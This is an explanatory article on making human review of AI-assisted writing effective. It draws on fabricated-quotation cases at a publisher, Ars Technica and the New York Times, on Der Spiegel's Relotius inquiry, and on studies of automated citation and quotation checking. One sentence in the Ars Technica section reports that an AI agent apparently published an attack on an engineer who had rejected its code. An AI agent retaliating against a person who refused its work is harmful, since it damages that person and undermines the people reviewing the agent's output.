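# Human review gates for AI-assisted publishing, and how to keep them from becoming rubber stamps

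## What a review gate is for, and how errors get past one

A review gate is a publishing step where a named person must approve, change or reject a text before it can go out. Newspapers, book publishers and research groups had review gates long before chatbots existed. The gates matter more now because writers use large language models (the software behind ChatGPT and Claude) to research, summarise, draft and polish, and these models write just as fluently when they get facts wrong.

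Publishers often answer worries about AI-assisted work by promising that a person reviews it. The Wall Street Journal tells readers that a journalist reviews any work with AI inputs before it runs. Cleveland.com, an American local news site, says much the same about the AI-assisted stories from its "Express Desk". So does Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites that has admitted to using the bylines of people who did not exist. All three statements appear in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom mistakes in the trade publication Press Gazette. An outsider can learn little from such a promise without knowing what the reviewer does.

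Reviewers at a gate check a draft one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement that somebody could check and find false, such as a figure, a quotation or a cause. A short sentence can contain several claims. "The minister resigned on 3 March because of the audit" contains three, because the resignation, the date and the reason each need checking. A primary source is the original record behind a claim, such as a recording, a document or a dataset, or the person quoted. A summary of that record, including one from a chatbot, is not a primary source even if it is accurate.

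An escaped error is one that was in the draft at review and was still there at publication. A rubber stamp is an approval given without checking whether the text is true. Careful reviewers also miss errors, and rubber-stamping a draft that happens to be correct does no visible harm, so a bad gate can run for years with a clean record.

### Four jobs that share a name

Much of the trouble starts with the word "review", which people use for four different jobs.

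Proofreading means checking spelling, punctuation and layout. Editing for sense means checking whether the argument holds together and whether a reader will follow it. Both require only the draft. Checking facts means comparing each claim with its primary source, so the reviewer needs the sources too. Accepting responsibility means agreeing to answer for the text after publication.

A false quotation can get past every reviewer if it is spelled correctly and fits the argument well. The proofreader has no reason to change it, and the editor may even like it because it makes the point neatly. The publisher's representative then approves the text because two competent people have already reviewed it. All three can truthfully say they reviewed the draft, even though none of them checked the quotation.

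Book publishing often leaves out fact-checking by design. Paul Bogaards, for many years a publicity executive at the publisher Knopf, points out in beSpacific's *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren’t Remotely Ready for AI* that contracts do not oblige publishers to check facts. Authors who want a check usually have to arrange it themselves, and usually they don't. News organisations tend to make reporters mainly responsible for checking facts, with copy editors also checking names and dates. That arrangement made some sense when reporters took quotations from their own notebooks.

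A text can also name someone as responsible who did none of the other jobs, so a byline alone is not evidence of review. Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter at Cleveland's Plain Dealer, found her byline on a Cleveland.com story published while she was on her honeymoon. She complained that she had neither written nor reviewed any of it. The site removed her name and said the byline was an error, Tobitt reports.

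### What AI drafting gets wrong

Some errors that language models introduce into a draft are much easier to see than others. For a review gate, the important difference is whether the reviewer could find the error from the draft alone.

| Error | Can a reviewer see it in the draft alone? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover chatbot reply in the text | Yes | Reading the text |
| Dead link, or a false DOI (the permanent identifier of an academic paper) | Yes, with a click | The click |
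| Impossible date or wrong weekday | Yes | A calendar |
| Invented quotation | Rarely | The cited work, or the speaker |
| Paraphrase inside quotation marks | Rarely | The recording, transcript or original text |
| Genuine quotation credited to the wrong work | No | The cited work |
| Real source that does not support the claim | No | The relevant passage |
| Altered figure | Only if it clashes with another figure in the draft | The dataset or document |
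| Omission | Rarely | The whole record, beyond the cited passage |

The errors in the lower rows are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. If a survey of 1,240 people becomes a survey of 1,420, the sentence reads just as well. Omissions are even worse because there is no false sentence to find. A summary of a drug trial could report every benefit correctly but leave out the side effects, and a reviewer who compared each sentence with its source would approve them all.

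A working link shows only that a page exists, so a reviewer has to read the page to check that it contains the quoted words.

Errors from the top of the table also reach publication. In April 2026 Space Daily, one of the Brown Brothers Media sites, ran an article whose first sentence was a chatbot's reply to its user, saying that it had its verified sources and would now write the piece. Either nobody approved that article or somebody approved it without reading the first line. In a milder case, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported that the Sacramento Bee's evening roundups, which came from an AI drafting tool, mixed up the days of the week. A reviewer could have caught that by checking a calendar. An outsider who finds such errors has good reason to doubt the same outlet's quotations, which take far more work to check.

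### "The Future of Truth"

The best-documented failure of 2026 involves *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*, which Steven Rosenbaum, an American media entrepreneur, published in May. Five days after its release, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the New York Times, called Rosenbaum to ask whether he had a citation for a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. The story was on the paper's front page two days later.

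Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that his manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations. Early on, he writes, the AI errors were sloppy and easy to spot, such as dead links, false DOIs and quotations with no source. But some errors that "read cleanly" survived. Fortune, which ran the essay, reports that 26 quotations did not hold up.

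Rosenbaum had a reputation to repair and a new edition to promote when he wrote this, so his account needs a second witness. The Times investigation, which ran in syndication as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, backs him on the central point. Its reporters found more than half a dozen bad quotations in the sections they examined, and hardly any of them would have looked odd on the page:

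- The book has the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror. Swisher told the Times that she never said it.
- It credits two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett replied that neither is in her book and that both are wrong as psychology.
- It quotes Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, in her own genuine words, but cites her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. She had spoken them in a radio interview in 2023.
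- It quotes Lee McIntyre, who studies "post-truth" politics, in a sentence whose first part is accurate. He had not said the second part verbatim.

McIntyre's case is the hardest for a reviewer to catch. He told the Times that the ideas in the flagged quotations agreed with his work, so a reader who knew that work well would probably have let them pass. A reviewer who knew Barrett's work might have caught the lines invented for her, since they contradict her views on emotion, but an ordinary editor would not have known that.

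The sources that would have exposed these errors were easy to reach. Two were published books, and the others were the speakers themselves. The Times reached Swisher by text message and Barrett and McIntyre by email. It is unclear whether anyone at review checked the books, and BenBella Books, whose imprint published the title, did not respond to the Times. Rosenbaum said that editors challenged citations, but this does not show that they checked the text. An editor can challenge a citation by asking the author for a source, and the author can answer in good faith with the title of a real book, but they would have to check its text to discover that the quotation is missing.

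The figures Rosenbaum offers as proof of effort are therefore weak evidence of checking. Tracked changes record edits to the wording, so an editor who reads a fluent fake quotation and moves on leaves none, and neither does an editor who looks up a quotation and finds it correct.

Adding readers who don't have the sources does little to help either. The podcaster Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, reports about 20 fabricated quotations in a book that some 30 people worked on. (The gap between 20 and 26 may come from counting different things, since a genuine quotation with the wrong source fails a check without being a fabrication.) If each of the 30 had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing any given fake, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. At that rate, the manuscript would have needed roughly 470 fakes for 20 to get through, but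 Rosenbaum puts the book's citations at a little over 400. So the typical reader's chance must have been far below one in ten, or the readers missed the same things for the same reason. Both are probably true, given that many of the 30 will have had other jobs to do.

The Times evidence only partly supports Rosenbaum's suggestion that the AI "fixed" some quotations during 15 months of editing, which would mean that correct text became wrong late in the process. McIntyre's half-true sentence fits that explanation. Broussard's fits less easily, because it isn't obvious why polishing the wording would move a radio interview into a book. That looks more like a research error. Rosenbaum also told the Times in May that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in "research, writing and editing", so errors could have entered at several stages. A single source check at any stage would catch an error from the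 research, but an error introduced during polishing would get past every earlier check.

### Two quotations that nobody had said

The other two cases are smaller, and they show more exactly how a paraphrase ends up inside quotation marks.

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Two days after publication, the site replaced the story with an apology from its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

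The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, explained what happened in a public statement, which Harrison Dupré quotes at length in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract verbatim passages from source material. When the tool failed, he turned to ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that looked like the exact text he had asked for, and he mistook it for a direct quotation. This is his own account, but it is an unflattering one, and the way the error happened is ordinary.

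The quotations could have been checked against Shambaugh's blog. Particle.news' *Ars Technica Retracts Story After AI-Fabricated Quotes Were Attributed to a Source* summarises his complaint that they appeared neither there nor anywhere else. A reviewer who searched the blog for one quotation would have found it missing in under a minute. It is unknown whether an editor had the blog open before publication. Edwards said his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the error, and Fisher called it an isolated incident, but neither statement describes what check the article had passed.

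The New York Times made a similar mistake a month before it exposed Rosenbaum's. On 14 April its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats", supposedly in a March speech. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the passage ran on page A7 of the print edition and was corrected on 1 May, seventeen days later. The paper's editors' note, reproduced in Willison's *Quoting New York Times Editors’ Note*, explained that the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation". The corrected article quotes a different speech, from April.

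A recording or transcript of the March speech would have exposed the error. The Times rightly wrote that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned, but this leaves open whether any editor had the speech or asked for it. The Times gave CJR no further comment. It sent its freelancers a reminder of its rules on generative AI, and Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* reprints it. But the bureau chief is not a freelancer, and a rule about who may use the tools would not by itself ensure that an editor sees a transcript.

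Outsiders found all of these errors. A New York Times reporter questioned Rosenbaum about his book, and the misquoted man alerted Ars Technica. In the Poilievre case, the outsider seems to have been a reader named Iris, who replied to the bureau chief's post about the article the day after it appeared, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes another case, in which a European journalist's fabricated quotations came to light after a Dutch freelancer grew suspicious and contacted the people quoted. These cases show that the checks were feasible, since people with no access to the newsroom or the manuscript managed them. They cannot show how often gates fail, because errors that editors catch don't become news stories.

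### What the reviewer needs

A gate that could have stopped these quotations needs four things. The first is access to the sources, because the other three achieve little without it. The reviewer needs the text of the blog post, the speech or the page of Barrett's book, not just its title. Rosenbaum's own lesson from the affair, given in Harbinger, is to open every link and confirm that the exact quoted words are on the page.

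The reviewer also has to look for what is false. An editor reading the article for flow would have had no reason to compare it with Shambaugh's blog, even with the blog open. Somebody has to set aside time for such checks. Checking 400 citations in a book like Rosenbaum's, at five minutes each, would take about 33 hours.

The last requirement is authority to stop publication. If a reviewer finds a fabricated quotation an hour before the deadline and can only recommend a change, whoever controls the deadline decides whether to publish it. The three cases offer no evidence on this requirement, because there is no sign that a reviewer in any of them found a bad quotation and was overruled.

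## Linking every claim to a source the reviewer can open

An editor who receives only a draft has to find the sources before checking anything, and many editors will skip that close to a deadline. The writer can save the editor that search by including a source file that links each claim to the exact passage or record supporting it. The file can be a spreadsheet with a folder of documents, or a copy of the draft with notes in the margin. The format matters much less than how quickly the reviewer can get from a sentence to its evidence.

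### Building the source file

Suppose a writer drafts a 1,200-word explainer on a government report about flood walls with a chatbot's help. Of its 40 claims, six are quotations, 10 are figures, and the other 24 are about events, causes, legal rules and the like.

The writer first splits the draft into those 40 claims and numbers them. A cause that follows a "because" gets its own number, so that the reviewer checks it separately from the figure before it.

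Next, the writer opens the source for each claim and copies the supporting passage into the file, along with its page, table row, section number or time in a recording. A link to a 180-page PDF is not specific enough on its own. If the writer calculated a percentage used in the draft, the file should include both original numbers and the calculation. The writer should copy each passage from the source itself rather than ask the chatbot for it, because a chatbot can misquote a document.

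Some claims will turn out to have no source, and the writer marks them as unsourced. The writer can then look for a record, cut the claim, or weaken it to something a record does support. The worst response is to paste in a link that looks about right. Editors encourage this if they treat every missing source as a sign of sloppy work, so they should make clear that marking a claim as unsourced is fine at this stage.

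Finally, the writer hands over the draft and the source file together, with the same version number on both, because the file no longer matches the draft if somebody rewords it. The reviewer should also read the draft for claims that the writer forgot to list, since nobody will check a claim that has no row in the file.

Five rows from the flood-wall file might look like this:

| No. | Claim in the draft | Source and location | Passage |
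|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The chief engineer said: "We are patching walls we should have replaced ten years ago." | Recording of the press briefing, 14:32 | "We are patching walls we should have replaced ten years ago." |
| 11 | The ministry rated 1,240 of 8,300 flood walls as poor | Report, page 31, table of ratings | "Poor: 1,240. All walls: 8,300." |
| 19 | Poor maintenance caused most of last winter's wall failures | Report, page 47 | "Of the 62 walls that failed, 41 had missed at least one scheduled inspection." |
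| 27 | Landowners must repair flood walls on their land | Flood Walls Act, section 12(1), current version | "The owner of land on which a flood wall stands must keep the wall in repair." |
| 33 | The ministry held the report back for three months | None found | None |

Claim 19 cites a real source that does not support it. The page number is right, and the passage reports that 41 of the 62 walls that failed had missed an inspection, which is "most" of them. But it does not show that the missed inspections caused the failures. The water may have risen higher than the builders had planned for, and the walls that survived may have missed just as many inspections. A reviewer with only a link and a page number could easily approve the claim. With the passage next to the claim, it is much easier to see the error and to see that the claim should say about two-thirds of the walls that failed had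 missed an inspection.

Claim 33 might be true, but it should stay out of the article until someone finds a record of it. The writer may have heard it from somebody at the ministry, or the chatbot may have made it up.

### What counts as a primary source

The right record depends on the kind of claim, and for each kind there is a convenient substitute that writers tend to reach for.

| Claim | Primary source | Common substitute |
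|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A recording, the speaker's own published text, or the speaker | Another article that quotes the speaker |
| Figure | The dataset or table it comes from, with its definition and date | A press release |
| Scientific finding | The full paper, including methods and results | The abstract, or news coverage |
| Legal rule | The statute or judgment, in the version that applies on the relevant date | A law firm's summary |
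| Event | A record made at the time, or a person who was there | A later retelling |

Events cause the most trouble, because even a person who was there can get them wrong. *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the German news magazine Der Spiegel's report on an inquiry into a reporter who had invented stories, also covers smaller lapses by his colleagues. One colleague described a packed, enormous hall at an American science conference, with a crowd gathered to hear a former presidential adviser. A man in the audience who had photographed the room from the last row said it was one of the smaller ones and held 250 people at most. The colleague, who had also been there, explained that he only meant the session was well attended compared with others that day.

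Another article described the mother of a dead protester watching the smoke of the 2017 Hamburg riots from her hotel room. She had already gone home to Genoa by then, and the room faced an inner courtyard. Der Spiegel attributed the error to ambiguous remarks she had made by phone.

Checkers at the magazine also complained to the inquiry that reporters would state something as fact when only one person had told them. The source a claim needs depends on its wording. A recording of the mayor is enough to support "The mayor said that the wall had been leaking for weeks", but "The wall had been leaking for weeks" needs a maintenance log or somebody who saw the leak. The inquiry recommended two independent sources for any important statement of fact.

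An AI summary can't replace any of these records, because checking an AI-assisted draft against a summary shows only whether the two texts agree. If the model misread the document, both may contain the same mistake. A summary can still help the reviewer find the right page.

### Citations that nobody opens

The evidence suggests that people mostly don't follow links, but that links make them more trusting anyway. Giving a reviewer a draft with plenty of links is therefore probably not enough to get doubtful claims checked.

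Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and asked each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. The answers were up to three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got random ones taken from other people's questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

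Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked one.

The experiment counted a citation as "checked" when someone hovered the mouse over it, which displayed the web address, so the number of people who went on to read a source could be far lower than the 10% suggests. A writer who summarised this experiment as "readers opened one citation in ten" would be citing a real paper for a finding it does not contain, and a reviewer with only the abstract would not notice.

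These people were not editors, had not been told to look for errors, and faced no consequences for missing one. A professional reviewer should do better than 10%. The finding about trust is more worrying for a review gate, because a draft with a link after every sentence looks as if somebody has already checked it.

In the experiment, the chatbot wrote its answer first, and the researchers' software then searched Google for that answer and attached the top results as the "relevant" citations. Writers do much the same when they look for a source for a sentence a chatbot has already written. The search will usually find a page on the right topic, but the page may not support the sentence.

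Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students, describes an audit of 3,078 articles in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). The AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half of the staff spent a month of summer 2025 comparing the flagged text with its cited sources. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant-looking sources, but the information was not in those sources. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

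Sources that did not exist were much rarer. The audit found them in 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, according to a summary by a forum user, Takapapatapaka. A reviewer who checked only that each source existed would therefore have caught about a dozen bad articles and passed more than a hundred others.

The same forum thread shows why summaries make poor sources, even when people write them. Takapapatapaka wrote in a summary that most of the AI text made correct statements. Another reader tried to correct this by writing that the statements were not correct. Neither version matches Wiki Education's position, which is that when a claim fails verification, nobody can tell from the source whether it is true.

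The two-thirds figure does not carry over to a newsroom. The audit covered only text that a detector had flagged, most of it written by inexperienced contributors using chatbots from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but Wiki Education's update six months later, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), still describes unsupported citations as a frequent problem.

Wiki Education's current procedure is close to a source file. When Pangram flags a text, staff remove it from the live article and ask the contributor to confirm every claim by quoting the paragraph that supports it. If the contributor can't, the text stays out. This puts the work on the person who added the claims, which seems fair, since Wiki Education believes its staff spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the contributors spent making them. Looking for a paragraph to quote also forces the contributor to open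 the source, perhaps for the first time.

### How magazine fact-checking works

Long before chatbots, some magazines gave their reviewers access to sources. They employed checkers, separate from the writer and the editor, who went through the manuscript claim by claim with the writer's material at hand. In the most thorough version, this material includes notes, recordings, and contact details for the people in the story, so that the checker can call them.

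Der Spiegel has one of the largest fact-checking departments in the world. In 2019 it had about 80 staff, around 50 of whom verified articles, and most of them specialised in a subject. The magazine's rules required writers to note the source of each statement on the manuscript and attach the documents, sorted, with the relevant passages marked. This amounts to a source file on paper, although Der Spiegel's inquiry found that writers did not always provide it.

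The department's head, Hauke Janssen, told Digiday, a trade publication, that a 2008 University of Hamburg paper had counted 1,153 corrections in a single issue. That count does not separate factual corrections from other kinds, and it does not include errors the checkers missed.

### What Der Spiegel's checkers could have tested

In December 2018 Der Spiegel revealed that Claas Relotius, one of its star reporters, had been fabricating material for years. He had written or contributed to about 60 articles in the magazine and on its website, some of them almost entirely fiction, and had won about 40 prizes. His colleague Juan Moreno exposed him after they worked together on a story about the US–Mexican border.

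Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute told Bangor Daily News (2018) that checking of this kind can find inaccuracies but isn't designed to catch deliberate fabrication. The Relotius case partly supports this. Relotius specialised in reportage, which relies on scenes that only the reporter has witnessed, and Der Spiegel's rules required less checking for descriptions of places and social settings. He attributed details that couldn't be verified to his own observation or to files he claimed to have seen on the spot. He also steered the checkers by asking them to look again at some minor point and telling them not to bother with another because he had it from the local police.

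But an editor could have checked many of his inventions from a desk. In 2015 a reader ran a few Google searches on a Relotius story about an Englishwoman who had used a First World War shell as a vase. The woman and the shell were real, but the reader found errors in the details and sent the magazine a careful list. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had replied. Relotius had apparently copied the details, including the mistakes, from British newspapers and kept the most dramatic ones.

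A commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, gives two more examples. The US government keeps records of the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, so a checker could have looked into his story about a Yemeni man supposedly held there for 14 years. A checker could also have tried to contact the woman at the centre of his story about American executions.

Moreno spent one night reading American newspapers and found that a militiaman whom Relotius called "Jaeger" in the border story appeared in the New York Times under a different name. He warned the magazine's checker, who replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. Moreno then travelled to the United States and found the men, who both said on video that they had never met Relotius.

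The rules partly determined what the checkers could test. They could not watch a scene on another continent, but they could have asked for a phone number. The checking department's own managers concluded in January 2019 that very careful checking could have exposed the fabrications if the checkers had been sceptical of Relotius from the start. A single checker handled all the articles from Relotius's department, whatever the subject, and seldom asked the specialists for help. Colleagues had noticed that manuscripts came back from him almost free of corrections. He settled many points in conversation, so nobody else could tell which ones he had resolved.

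Other people then relied on a check that had never really happened. Colleagues at the magazine's television arm noticed that a boy in one of Relotius's stories did not match the boy they had filmed in Iraq, but they did not pursue the discrepancy, partly because they assumed the checkers had verified the article.

The affair also shows that any source file can mislead a reviewer, because the writer assembles it. When Moreno's videos reached the editors, Relotius showed them an altered email that seemed to prove he had spoken to one of the militiamen. The original, from the man's wife, asked how he could have written about the militia without coming to see them, and staff found it only when they opened his work mailbox. For the most damaging claims in a draft, a reviewer should therefore get the record independently of the writer, by going to the original website or phoning the speaker.

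AI errors are usually easier to catch than this, so a procedure that a determined liar can beat may still work very well on honest mistakes. A writer misled by a chatbot has no reason to forge an email or distract the checker. If someone had asked Benj Edwards of Ars Technica for the source of his Shambaugh quotations, he would presumably have gone to the blog and found that they weren't there.

The inquiry proposed that Der Spiegel pick one article a week at random for a deeper check using the reporter's notes, photographs and recordings, and contact details for everyone involved, including interpreters and drivers. It also proposed that checkers refuse any manuscript without marked sources. A review gate should go further and block publication of any draft without a source file, because an article that checkers refuse could otherwise run unchecked.

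Brigitte Fehrle, a member of the inquiry, later wrote in the Organization of News Ombudsmen's *The Relotius Scandal* that it was fortunate Relotius had also deceived other serious publications, because their editors had to ask whether it could have happened to them.

### Who checks the draft in Cleveland, and against what

Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes the "AI rewrite desk" at Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer. Reporters send the information they gather to Joshua Newman, the rewrite specialist, who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn it into an article. Newman and the reporter then both verify the article, including the quotations, which the newsroom has found the AI is most likely to get wrong.

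This is better than having an editor read the article with no background, because one of the two checkers did the reporting. But it's unclear from the published account what Newman compares the draft with. If he has only the reporter's notes, he can catch anything ChatGPT changed, but he would need the recording to catch a mistake in the notes. The reporter may remember the interview well enough to spot the mistake, but someone who misheard a quotation isn't the best person to check it.

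Some articles start from a press release or a meeting transcript that a reporter has merely forwarded. Newman can check these articles more easily against the document, but a press release is a primary source only for what the organisation announced and does not establish that the announcement is true.

Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told Columbia Journalism Review that errors come up but none had made it to publication. She can only know about errors that somebody noticed. The second check also depends on someone asking the reporter, which by Kaitlin Durbin's account did not happen with her honeymoon byline. A source file with a space for each checker's initials would have shown that this check was missing.

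Under a 2026 Ars Technica rule, staff may describe material as "reviewed" only if they have examined it directly. The same rule works well for a source file. A writer who has read only a chatbot's summary of the flood-wall report has not reviewed the report, and should not list it as a source until they have opened it. The rule makes the writer's statement more honest, but it does not by itself give an editor the document or add a second person's check.

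### Sources that are hard to open

**Confidential sources.** If a reporter has promised not to reveal who provided a document or an interview, the source file can use a code in place of the name. A senior editor who knows the identity can then check the record and note that they have done so. Der Spiegel's inquiry recommended that the head of the department always know the real name, and that the editor-in-chief be involved if revealing it could endanger the person. It also told checkers to read such passages especially critically, since they can't phone the source themselves. The reviewer's approval should record which claims they accepted on a colleague's word. None of this material should be stored in a shared folder or entered into a chatbot that the publisher does not control.

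**Paywalls.** If the reviewer has no subscription, the writer can supply a copy of the relevant pages. The copy should include the paragraphs before and after the passage, because a cropped screenshot can leave out an important qualification. The abstract of a paywalled scientific paper is not a substitute for the full text. If neither the writer nor the reviewer can get the paper, the claim has no usable source and should be handled like claim 33. Dated copies of free web pages are also worth keeping, since the pages can change or disappear.

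When a source is in a foreign language, the source file should contain both the original passage and a translation, and someone who reads the language should compare them. Machine translation can help find the passage, but it is AI output and needs checking like any other. For example, the Spiegel inquiry describes the lapses by Relotius's colleagues as *Verfälschungen* (distortions) and expressly not as *Fälschungen* (fabrications). Translating both words as "falsifications" would accuse several reporters of what the inquiry had cleared them of, and a reviewer with only the English text couldn't tell.

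**Very long documents.** Columbia Journalism Review's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards?* asks whether a journalist who has used AI to analyse fifty pages of documents should then review all fifty, but doesn't answer the question. How much to review depends on what the draft claims. To check that the ministry rated 1,240 walls as poor, the reviewer needs the table on page 31, the definition of "poor" and any notes to the table. Reading the other 179 pages would add little.

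Some claims depend on the whole document. If the explainer states that the ministry gives no date for completing the repairs, no single passage can support this, because a date could be anywhere in the report. Somebody has to read the full report, or at least search it for words such as "complete", "deadline" and the coming years and read the chapters on repairs and funding, then record in the source file what they read and searched for. If there is no time for that, the writer can narrow the claim to what they have read, for example by saying that the chapter on repairs gives no completion date.

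## What software can check before a person reads

Once a draft has a source file, software can check in seconds whether a link opens, whether a cited book exists and whether a quoted sentence appears in a transcript. An AI model can suggest whether a passage supports a claim, but a person has to confirm the answer. A person also has to judge whether a source is reliable and whether the draft is fair and leaves out anything important.

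In the flood-wall draft, software can check the chief engineer's quotation (claim 4) against the briefing transcript. A model might flag that the passage cited for claim 19 doesn't show what caused the failures. Neither check would reveal that the ministry had a reason to undercount poor walls, or that the explainer leaves out the people who live behind them.

AI tools can struggle even to tell how relevant a source is to a topic. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools the 102 articles behind a published review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. All three tools identified the 18 articles that dealt with the plume in substance, but they also put 40% to 79% of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in the same group. Outdated models don't explain these errors, since two of the tools ran on GPT-5.6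 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### Links and references

A link checker requests a page and records whether the server returns it. This needs no AI, but a working link doesn't show that the source supports the claim. For *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a test report full of deliberate errors and misleading citations. Its links worked 98.4% of the time, but the sources supported only 18.4% of the cited claims.

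Software can check that a cited work exists by looking up its title, authors and DOI in databases. No database holds everything, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a reference is fake. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) lists non-English journals and media outlets among the sources of false alarms. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) labels unmatched references "needs web check", which is a better label for editors than "fabricated".

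Chatbots do badly at checking whether references are real. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 100 references, half of them invalid, and let the models search online. On average they got 38% right, which is worse than random guessing. The best model scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references.

Checking references works much better when it starts with a database lookup. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised the share of bad references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of good ones it flagged from 41% to 48%. Ordinary lookup software that passed only doubtful entries to Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, and the combination caught 99% of the bad references and flagged about 4% of the good ones. The researchers developed the lookup software alongside the test, so they treat this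 result as an upper bound on performance.

The false alarms matter because somebody has to look into each one. In a book with 400 genuine references, an editor would have to investigate 16 of them at a 4% false-alarm rate. At 48%, it would be 192, and few editors would still be investigating carefully by the hundredth.

### Matching quotations

A quotation matcher could have caught the false quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh and Pierre Poilievre if it had been given Shambaugh's blog and Poilievre's speech. It should search the original record rather than the passage pasted into the source file, because that passage may contain the same false words.

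The matching goes like this:

1. Extract the plain text of the source and the words inside the draft's quotation marks.
2. Normalise both texts, which means removing differences that don't matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, change everything to lower case, make quotation marks and dashes uniform, and reduce repeated spaces to one. PDFs need extra work, because extraction can leave hyphens from line breaks and spaces in the middle of words. *ResearchQA* (2026) reports that accurate quotations regularly fail an exact search for this reason.
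3. Search the source for the exact string.
4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, search for each piece and check that the pieces occur in the same order. Show the reviewer the missing words too, since an ellipsis can hide a "not".
5. If there is no exact match, find the closest passage and mark every difference.

Suppose a chatbot had reworded the engineer's remark. The reviewer should see something like this:

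| Where | Words |
|---|---|
| Draft | "We are **repairing** walls we should have replaced **a decade** ago." |
| Recording | "We are **patching** walls we should have replaced **ten years** ago." |

The meaning is close, but "patching" is a criticism and "repairing" isn't, and the draft presents the words as hers.

A check that allows loose matches would pass this paraphrase. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging how original a research paper is, doubles the number of matching words, divides by the total number of words in both texts, and accepts any quotation that scores above 0.6. Each version of the engineer's sentence has 11 words, and eight of them match in order, so the score is 16 divided by 22, or 0.73.

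A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the draft quoted the engineer as saying "We are not patching walls we should have replaced ten years ago", the score would be 22 divided by 23, or 0.96. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) uses a similar measure and labels any score of 0.8 or higher "exact", so it would accept the opposite of what she said. Matching by meaning is no safer. *ResearchQA* points out that it would pass an invented quotation on the right topic. Software can use similarity to find the closest passage, but shouldn't use it to decide whether the quotation is correct.

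Even a perfect match shows only that the words are in the text the software searched. If software also produced the transcript, somebody still needs to listen to the recording at 14:32.

An accurate quotation may also fail to support the sentence it accompanies. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer medical questions and back each claim with exact words from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. In one answer, it advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose, not the week. When the researchers had a model search the rest of what Opus 5 had read, the supported share rose to 85%. Most of the gap came from incomplete quotations rather than invented claims, but a reviewer who saw only the quotations couldn't have known that.

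### Whether a passage supports a claim

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this harder judgement on roughly 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. He corrupted some of them by substituting a different case or changing only the page number, then gave the models the passage making the claim and the text of the cited page. The models caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case but far fewer of those with the wrong page number.

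Leung and colleagues used 624 pairs of claims and sources from one of their own test reports, covering 25 topics. They published the share of good claims that models rejected. The figures for false approvals below are calculated from their other scores.

| Test | Bad citations approved | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verma, court opinions, wrong page | 39–63% | 4–44% |
| Verma, legal briefs, wrong page | 17–48% | 5–52% |
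| Leung and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | about 14% | 18% |
| Leung and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | about 2% | 47% |

The two tests probably had different results because they involved different kinds of error. Many of the false claims in the report contradicted their sources, such as one that called a Taylor series a finite sum when the cited textbook said infinite. A wrong page from the right case usually covers the same dispute without saying what the writer claims. Claim 19 in the flood-wall draft is closer to the second kind.

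Neither answer key is perfect. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time on a small sample, so some answers counted as misses may have been correct. For the test report, a person reviewed verdicts from six AI models, two of which were later among the eight tested. Seeing those verdicts first may have influenced the reviewer.

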